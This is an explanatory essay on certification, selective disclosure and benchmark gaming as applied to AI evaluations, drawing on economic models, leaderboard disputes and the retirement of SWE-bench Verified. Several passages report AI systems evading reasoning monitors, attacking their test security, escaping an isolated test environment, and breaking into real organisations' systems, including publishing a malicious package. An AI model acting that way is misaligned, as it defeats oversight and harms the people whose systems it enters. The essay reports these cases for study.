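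If coarse grades exist to attract sellers, they should be rarer where sellers must be graded. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 comparable mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen acknowledge that governments may be more willing to require labels for things that are easy to measure.

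Whitmeyer (2026) gives another reason to merge some grades in *Labels*, which is that sellers spend effort chasing them. Each grade has to be hard enough to earn that weaker sellers don't try to imitate stronger ones. Giving the very weakest sellers one default grade that requires no effort reduces the effort needed for every higher grade. Buyers lose little, because the merged sellers were nearly alike. This argument doesn't support merging the top grades, because few sellers above them would save effort.

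For AI, the case for coarse grades is strongest when an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation, for example to get early access to an unreleased model. The case is weak for models already on sale, because an evaluator such as Artificial Analysis can buy access and publish an exact score, whether or not the developer would have applied for one.

### Who pays and who sets the standard

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, found that buyers learn more when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do. Suppose 30% of products are good. A good product is worth 100 to buyers and costs 50 to make, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs nothing. Without certification, buyers will pay at most the average value, 44, so sellers would lose money making good products.

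If the seller can buy an honest and exact certificate, good sellers buy it and bad sellers don't, so a missing certificate is as informative as a certificate. The certifier can charge 50, and 30% of sellers pay, so it earns an average of 15 per seller.

If the buyer has to pay for certification, buyers learn nothing about the seller from a missing certificate. The certifier's best fee is 20. Good sellers ask 60 for their product, and three in seven bad sellers copy them. A buyer who sees this price thinks there is a 50% chance that the product is good. At 50%, the buyer is most uncertain, so a check is worth the most. Buyers who see the high price pay for a check only two times in three, so some of them buy a bad product for 60. The certifier earns 8 per seller.

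Sellers also pay in Lizzeri's model, but the certifier reveals almost nothing. The products in his model sell equally well without the information, so certification only moves money from sellers to the certifier. In Stahl and Strausz's model, by contrast, information makes it profitable to produce good products, and the certifier can take a share of the gain. They also assume that the certifier is honest, so their result doesn't show that having developers pay would be safe if a certifier could win business by giving lenient results.

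The certifier may also prefer to offer a precise test that few sellers take rather than a coarser one that everybody takes. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) models sellers who don't know their quality in advance and can hide a bad result. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 100 to buyers, and is worth half as much to the seller. The certifier could sell an exact test to every seller for 25. It could also charge about 33 and sell to only three quarters of them, earning the same total from fewer tests. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller without a certificate had a bad result or never took the test.

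A regulator could make buyers better informed by allowing only a test that shows whether the product is worth 100. The certifier would then do best by selling the test to every seller for 25, and all the results would become public. Buyers couldn't tell a product worth 50 from one worth 0, but the average squared error in their estimates would fall from about 730 to about 420. A regulator that insisted on the most precise test available could therefore leave buyers less well informed.

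### What an AI risk level hides

OpenAI publishes risk levels for its models. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of the company's rules, the main categories are biological and chemical threats, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High level, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, for abilities that could create unprecedented routes. A model can also fall below both levels, so each category has three possible grades.

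The grades hide how capable a model is within its level. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking, and in September it released its first Critical one, GPT-6 Astra. A model that barely reached High and one that fell just short of Critical would both be labelled High. The Critical label also covers two abilities, and a model needs only one of them to qualify. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and the second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

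The levels also leave out how a model behaves. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Another test measured how often models given very hard hacking exercises tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With production safeguards off, Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If two models had Astra's hacking ability but one refused as rarely as Sol, both would still be Critical, because the level measures ability. A bank choosing an AI assistant might care more about the difference in behaviour than about the level.

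Some of the differences favour Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read to catch misbehaviour, and that it can sometimes evade those monitors when told to. So Astra, the model with the higher risk level, behaved better in these tests but was harder to monitor. The Critical risk level alone doesn't show this, though readers can find the details in OpenAI's reports.

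A level can also hide how sure the developer is. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September, after more tests, it believed that Astra had. OpenAI explained the change, but a developer that published only a level could use "Critical" for both a precaution and a firm finding.

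Harbaugh and Rasmusen's defence of coarse grades doesn't apply here, because OpenAI rates its own models and has no reluctant applicants to attract. OpenAI uses its risk levels to trigger action. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Such rules need a cut-off, but outsiders can't check where it falls unless the developer explains its tests.

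A higher risk level brings extra work and delay, so Kamenica and Gentzkow's reasoning suggests that a developer would favour tests that leave some dangerous models just below the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra the higher rating and delayed parts of its development, so Astra is not an example of this. But a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is, so a developer may partly welcome it.

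### What a certificate hides

A certificate can hide even more than a risk level. One example is ISO 9001, a standard for how organisations manage quality; ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. Asseyer and Weksler describe ISO 9001 certification as binary, since a company either gets the certificate or doesn't. Buyers can't tell a company that barely qualified from one that far exceeded the standard, or a company that failed from one that never applied.

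Both standards apply to an organisation's procedures. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one's model refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests and the other's refused 59%. A developer could also keep its certificate while replacing one model with the other.

Competition between auditors wouldn't add the missing detail. Several large accounting firms, including Deloitte and KPMG, certify companies against ISO 9001, and they all issue the same certificate. An auditor could compete by publishing a fuller report with the certificate, but a developer that barely passed would have little reason to choose that auditor.

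## Withholding unfavourable results

A developer that dislikes a test result can leave it unpublished. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that this can backfire. If buyers know that a seller has a result, they can take silence as a sign that the result is bad, and then every seller except the worst does better by publishing. Economists call this argument unravelling. AI developers still withhold many results, so some of the argument's assumptions must fail in their market.

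### How silence unravels

Suppose again that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay the quality they expect. Every developer has tested its model and knows its quality. If nobody publishes, every model sells for 0.5, so developers with results above 0.5 gain by publishing them. The remaining models then average 0.25, so developers with results between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. That lowers the average of the unpublished results to 0.125, and the process continues until buyers pay nothing for a model without a published result.

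Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't lie. The salesman can always reveal everything, so if he holds something back, buyers must be paying him at least as much as they would if they knew the truth. But buyers pay the average value of all the products that come with the same report. That average can't match or exceed the value of every product unless they are all worth the same, so the salesman ends up hiding nothing that would change what buyers pay. Vague claims don't help him either. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, buyers infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

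The argument holds only if publishing is free, buyers are very suspicious, and they know how much the seller knows. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an AI developer's customers cannot verify such a statement.

### Developers that may not have tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One possible answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. Jung and Kwon developed this idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). When a manager discloses nothing, investors can't tell whether the manager has no information or has bad news, so managers disclose only some of what they know.

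To see how this works for AI, let p be the probability that a developer has tested its model. A developer that hasn't tested can't prove it, so buyers pay the same price for every model without a published result. A developer with a result publishes it only if it is above that price. If T is the cut-off, the silent group contains untested models, which average 1/2, and models with hidden results, which average T/2. The average for the whole group is

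[(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT].

A developer whose result is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this average must equal T. Solving for T gives

T = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p.

At p = 0.75, the cut-off is 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 25 haven't tested, 25 have a result below 1/3 and hide it, and 50 publish. The untested models average 1/2 and the hidden results average 1/6, so the silent group's average equals the cut-off of 1/3, as it should.

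| Chance that a developer has tested | Hides results below | Untested, per 100 | Hiding a result, per 100 | Publishing, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90 |

As p approaches 1, the cut-off falls slowly to 0, which restores full unravelling. Even when buyers are 99% sure that a developer has tested, the developer can hide the worst 9% of possible results.

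Buyers in this example pay what models without published results are worth on average, but they can't tell which of those models are bad. At p = 0.75, a developer with a model of quality 0.1 can withhold its result and sell the model for 1/3. This comes at the expense of developers that never tested, whose models also sell for 1/3 but would otherwise sell for 1/2.

An untested developer therefore has a reason to test. At p = 0.75, it gets 1/3 if it stays silent. If it tests in secret and publishes only a result above 1/3, it expects about 0.56, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.22. If testing were cheap and always worked, p would rise towards 1 and developers could hide few unfavourable results by staying silent.

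Tests don't always work, however. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose a test in private and may get no usable result from it. A seller with a bad result can then claim to have none. One example is a PhD student who is looking for a job and has sent a paper to a journal. If the student doesn't mention the paper, employers can't tell whether the journal rejected it or hasn't replied yet.

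DeMarzo and colleagues found that these sellers choose accurate and reliable tests, which is good for buyers, but also tend to prefer simple pass/fail tests that are too easy. Suppose any test has a one in four chance of giving no usable result. With an exact test, the developer again hides results below 1/3. A pass/fail test with a pass mark of 1/3 earns the developer just as much on average, because it still hides the same results and the test only merges those it would have published into a single "pass". If the pass/fail test is cheaper, the developer will use it, and the average squared error in buyers' estimates will rise from about 0.037 to 0.056. A regulator could reduce the error to 0.045 by raising the pass mark to about 0.58.

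### Results that cost something to publish

The economist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling also stops if disclosure has a fixed cost, even when everyone knows that the seller has the information. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the condition for the cut-off, which also applies to a seller deciding whether to pay a certifier for an exact grade. In the example, developers therefore hide any result below twice the cost of publishing. If publishing costs 0.1, they hide results below 0.2, and if it costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

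Developers withhold more results when their tests are noisy. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) recounts Verrecchia's later finding that sellers hide less when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Suppose a noisy test moves buyers' estimates only between 0.25 and 0.75, with every estimate in that range equally likely. If publishing costs 0.1, developers hide the worst 40% of results, compared with 20% for an exact test. A developer that skimps on repeated runs therefore gives buyers less precise results and has more reason to withhold them.

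Putting a number on a web page takes almost no effort, but a developer also has to prepare the result for outsiders, and the details may help competitors or attackers. Smith points out that the effect on competitors depends on what the news is about. If a company has found a cheaper way to make its product, competitors may respond by producing less, so the company gains by announcing it. If it has found strong demand for a product that others also sell, an announcement may bring in more competition. Similarly, a developer might be happy to publish a high score but not to reveal which kinds of training data produced it.

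Sellers may even hide very good results. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a company may disclose only moderate results because good news could provoke someone else to act against it. An AI developer might similarly withhold a very high score on a hacking test if it expected the score to bring restrictions on its model.

It isn't always clear whether a seller stays silent because disclosure is costly or because buyers don't know what information it has. Smith suggests that cost is the better explanation when managers obviously have the information, as with the profits of a company's own divisions. Dye's explanation fits better when outsiders can't tell whether managers have it, as with the results of a drug trial that may not have finished. Outsiders can be fairly sure that a large AI developer has tested its flagship model for dangerous abilities, but much less sure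 that a company selling a product built on someone else's model has tested anything.

### Readers who trust silence

Even if disclosure is free and everyone knows that the seller has the information, unravelling fails when readers aren't suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers, who acted on what they learned. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

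A small change to the example shows how much trusting readers could matter. Suppose every developer has tested, but a share m of buyers think that a silent model is just an average one, worth 1/2. The other buyers correctly work out the average quality of silent models, T/2. If a developer's income depends on the average of what the two groups would pay, it is indifferent between publishing and silence when

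T = m × 1/2 + (1 − m) × T/2, so T = m / (1 + m).

If half the buyers are trusting, developers hide results below 1/3. The cut-off is the same when all buyers are suspicious but one developer in four hasn't tested. In the first case, though, the trusting buyers lose money, because they value models without published results at 1/2 when these are worth 1/6 on average. If only a quarter of buyers are trusting, the cut-off falls to 0.2.

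Jin and colleagues studied people playing a simple game in a laboratory, and a large company choosing an AI model may well be more suspicious than those players. But AI customers rarely get the repeated feedback that would teach them to be suspicious. A company that buys a model may never learn which results the developer left out or how bad they were.

### What AI developers leave out

The broadest evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The last two scores are not directly comparable because the index team changed what it measured. The team kept 100 indicators but rewrote many of them and added a new group on monitoring models after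 release. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 companies reported on themselves, but in 2025 six of the 13 didn't, so the team had to look for the information itself.

Comparing the same companies removes only some of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that didn't submit a report in 2025, which may account for part of their losses. Facts that a company has stopped publishing are better evidence of a retreat. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

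Most of the indicators concern matters such as training data and energy use, so a low score doesn't mean a company is hiding bad test results. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish tests of their models' capabilities and risks. However, the companies often omit the test setup, and none adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the test questions. A large overlap would make a high test score less impressive, so a developer that found one would have a reason not to disclose it.

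The differences between companies are more informative than the average score. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. If buyers took silence as bad news, low-scoring companies would be under pressure to disclose more. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company prioritises transparency, not industry-wide pressures.

They also found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed more than others, which would make sense if business customers are less trusting. But the AI Agent Index gives some reason to doubt this explanation. It covers 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking travel or processing invoices. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, public information was missing for 63% of safety items for business agents, compared with 43% for chat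 agents.

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents in the index disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and 23 of the agents had no published results from outside testers. Developers were much more willing to describe what their agents could do. Leon Staufer, who led the index, called this imbalance "a weaker form of safety washing". He also noted that many developers report on the safety of the underlying model but say little about the agent built on it, whose tools and memory can add risks.

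The index can't show how many of the 25 agents had results that their developers hid. Under the assumptions of the Dye example, five published results out of 30 would imply that developers had tested about nine agents and hidden the results for four, leaving 21 untested. If publishing were costly or readers too trusting, developers could have tested many more than four of the 25 and hidden the results. Either way, customers have no safety results for those 25 agents.

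In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which results four Chinese developers featured in the releases of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. They looked for seven families of tests that measure how well a model handles very long texts, and found no results from any of them in the main tables. All four developers included coding and agent tests in those tables.

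At least two of the developers had run some of the missing tests. DeepSeek reported a long-text score of 51.5, but only in a table for the base version of its model. Zhipu reported results for two of the tests, but for a smaller experimental model. So a lack of results doesn't fully explain the omissions, though neither kept its results secret.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own test, which suggests there was a weakness to find. They placed a school maths problem among unanswered maths questions in a text of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The models solved nearly every problem when it came at the end of the text but far fewer when it was in the middle.

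| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, and the surrounding text made a big difference. When it consisted of solved problems, three of the models did about equally well in both positions, even with 64,000 tokens, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro still dropped by 32 points at that length. These results don't show that the models would have scored badly on the seven missing families of tests. The developers may have left those out because they thought customers cared more about coding.

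Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, much like someone reading a main results table. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This rule would be hard to apply to an AI results table, because a score of 80% on one test may be less impressive than 50% on another.

### Why developers publish some bad news

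Developers also publish results that make them look bad. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, its competitor Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. One model had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems.

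In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a fuller account, adding a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

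Simple disclosure models don't explain bad news like this well, in AI or elsewhere. Smith cites a study in which Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma found that such models can't account for how often company managers issue bad forecasts. In these models, managers care only about the short-term share price. Real managers may also fear being sued for revealing bad news late, or want a reputation for openness. That reputation should be especially valuable to AI developers, who make so many claims that customers can't check.

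Unravelling may also have contributed. OpenAI's announcement gave every other developer a reason to search its own records, so outsiders could be more confident that a silent developer had looked and found something. In the Dye example, a developer with a result of 0.3 hides it when buyers think there is a 50% chance it has tested, but publishes it when they think the chance is 90%. Anthropic also encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews, which could make any silence from them look worse. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if Anthropic hadn't thought to look before.

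Under unravelling, a developer publishes bad news when people would otherwise assume something worse. Horne (2026) reported in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that Anthropic presented its incidents as a containment failure, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape. Publishing the result of the larger search also limited how bad readers should think things were. But the September assessment was less flattering than this account of the July report suggests. The models' behaviour was judged misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

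Anthropic might also have found it hard to keep the incidents quiet. An outside company had built the tests, and the organisations affected could have discovered the break-ins. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts to share with METR, which might have spotted it anyway. Outsiders sometimes report such incidents first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

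A few candid reports don't show how much bad news stays hidden. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed 13 organisations and found that the leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents, while the rest had made limited progress. It concluded that the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

METR's investigation could provide better evidence about Anthropic, which agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. A serious incident that Anthropic had known about and left out of its account would be direct evidence of withholding. If METR found none, outsiders would have more reason to trust Anthropic's account, but they would learn nothing about developers that haven't given similar access.

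## Reporting the best of many scores and training for the test

A developer can publish a score for every model it releases and still mislead. It can test many versions of a model and release only the one that scored highest, or it can train the model on material that resembles the test. Either way, the model achieved the published score, but the score makes it look better than it is.

### Why the highest of many scores is too high

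Every test score contains some luck. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that are all equally good and would all score 1,200 on a perfectly accurate test. The real test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of the versions score between 1,195 and 1,205. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,210 on average. A developer who publishes only that score overstates the model's quality by about 10 points, or two standard deviations.

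| Versions tested | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

The first few extra versions increase the overstatement most, and going from 27 to 50 adds only about one point. Using four times as many questions would halve the random error and so halve the overstatement.

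A reader who knows that the developer tested 27 equally good versions can subtract 10 points from the reported score. The corrected score is more reliable than a score from a single test, because the highest of 27 scores varies only about half as much as a single score when the tests are repeated.

A reader who doesn't know the number of tries can't make this correction. If a developer reports a score of 1,210, the best estimate of quality is 1,210 if it tested once, but 1,200 if it picked the best of 27 tries. A reader who thinks the two cases are equally likely should guess about 1,205, which is 5 points too low for the developer that tested once and 5 points too high for the one that tested 27 times. The developer that tested once can't prove it, just as Milgrom's salesman can't prove that he has reported everything he knows. Since readers will mark down its score anyway, it has a reason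 to test more versions.

Testing the chosen version again solves the problem, because its good luck in the first test won't carry over to the second.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, Arena's main leaderboard, scores models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A model that leads another by 10 points wins about 51% of the votes between them, and a 50-point lead means about 57%.

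In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The team also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to identify whose unreleased models Arena was testing under false names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from university laboratories. Developers saw the scores of their private versions and didn't have to publish them.

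The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's 27 versions, so they ran an experiment with Cohere's models. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. A gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in four. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so chance alone could move a model past four others.

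They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered strong candidates for release. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring between them. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other, though luck may have widened the gap.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing many versions, but their two estimates are inconsistent. The gain is about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text, but about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary box. By the arithmetic above, the first estimate requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second requires about 65.

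### How large the effect is

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that the spread determined the result. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. That gain matches the last row of the table, which implies a random error with a standard deviation of about 5 points. For Meta's 27 versions, the same error would produce a gain of about 10 points from luck.

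Arena also objected that the researchers had mixed up luck with real differences between versions. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the 27 versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the random error. The highest score will then be about 14 points above the average version's, with about half of that gap due to luck and half to a real improvement.

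This largely reconciles the two sides. If random error has a standard deviation of only 5 points, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions would be almost entirely real, meaning voters would still prefer the chosen version in a new test. The leaderboard would then correctly show which released model voters like more, but it would be a poor guide to which developer builds better models, because it would compare one developer's best of 20 with another's only entry.

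The two sides also disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunity to test privately. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that benefited a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's system could handle, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. Even if private testing was open to every developer, readers of the leaderboard didn't know how many versions each had tried.

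### What voters liked and what Meta released

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, one version reached second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its name included "Experimental", but many users assumed it was the model Meta had released. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers users had seen on the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

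The high score was for an experimental version of the model that customers couldn't use. Retesting that version would not have exposed this problem, because voters did like it.

People who worked at Meta have since given different accounts of its other scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A former Meta executive denied in 2025 that the company had trained its models on test questions (Fortune, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since a developer can choose a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions.

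Arena has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated in April) requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public one. When a developer has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

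The new votes fully correct for luck only if Arena discards the old ones. Arena may give a developer its private results after as few as 1,000 votes. The random error would then have a standard deviation of nearly 9 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 17 points too high. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce the overstatement to about 6 points, while counting only the new votes would eliminate it.

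Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing the score of every version and setting a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena still lets developers test several versions "subject to our system's constraints" and still reports those results to them privately.

### Why higher stakes make a score less informative

Training for the test is harder to correct for than selection, because some developers are better at it than others and readers don't know which. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik modelled this problem in *Muddled Information* (2019), with examples such as school tests and credit scores. In their model, people differ in how they would score without special effort and in how easily they can raise their score. When the rewards for a high score increase, scores reveal more about who is good at gaming the test and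 less about what the test was meant to measure.

To see why, suppose a developer's score is the quality of its model plus whatever it adds by gaming. Each extra point of gaming costs more than the last, but gaming is cheaper for developers that are good at it. Let g be a developer's gaming ability and s the stakes, meaning how much it gains when readers think its model is one point better. If readers raise their estimate of quality by b points for every extra point of score, the developer does best by adding

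s × b × g

points to its score.

Readers who understand this don't take scores at face value. The correct b is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally widely, this share is

b = 1 / (1 + s²b²).

| Stakes (s) | Points added per unit of gaming ability | Share of variation in scores due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
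| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

With no stakes, nobody games the test, and scores reflect only quality. When the stakes are 10, four fifths of the variation in scores comes from gaming ability. Readers then give a developer only 0.2 points of credit for each point of score, but the stakes are high enough that developers still benefit from gaming the test.

If all developers had the same gaming ability, they would all add the same number of points to their scores, and readers could subtract those points. The developers would waste effort on gaming, but the scores would be as informative as before. Scores lose information only because gaming ability varies and readers can't observe it.

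A benchmark can become less useful to its first readers when other people start to use it. Researchers may learn a lot from a little-known test, but once investors and customers follow it too, developers gain more from a high score and the researchers learn less from it. Frankel and Kartik point out that showing scores to more people can leave the existing observers worse informed.

Their model assumes that gaming is useless to buyers, which is often too strong an assumption for AI. A developer that trains a system on thousands of programming problems to raise its benchmark score may also make it better at programming. Their model applies best to training that raises the score on one test and improves little else.

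### Learning the leaderboard's questions

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena's data has such a narrow effect. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that questions and answers from Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

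| Share of training material from Arena | Wins on Arena-style questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena objected that a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge isn't the same as a leaderboard with human voters. Rankings on these questions closely match Arena's own, but that match might weaken if developers trained for the questions.

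The training in the experiment may still have been useful to customers. Real people wrote Arena's questions, and a model that answers them better may serve those people better. But a company that wants a model to summarise contracts would be wrong to infer from the higher score that the model had improved at summarising them.

Developers also had very unequal access to Arena's data, which would help some game the leaderboard more than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters received 29.7% between them. A developer that tests more private versions also collects more questions, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google trained on the data to climb the leaderboard.

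### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest case of a benchmark losing its value is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model gets a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and has to change the project's code. The model passes if the new code passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an older version and threw out the faulty ones.

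Sellers soon had more to gain from high scores. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the scores became a regular part of product launches and sales presentations. It also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers showing that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most of the faulty tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test required a function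 called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for.

About 82 of the 500 tasks were therefore faulty. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so honest progress could raise it only slightly further.

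OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. The tasks come from public code that AI developers routinely use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per task. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

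The two problems made each other worse. A model that has memorized the original solution can supply the unstated details that a faulty test requires, so the faulty tests favored models that had memorized solutions. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise in the best score. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so memorization may not explain the whole rise, but it could easily explain a gap as large as those developers advertise at a launch.

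None of this shows that anyone cheated, because the answers could have got into the training data by accident. OpenAI also didn't measure how many points each developer's model had gained from memorized answers. If they all gained equally, the ranking would still be right even though every score was too high. Frankel and Kartik's problem arises if some gained more than others.

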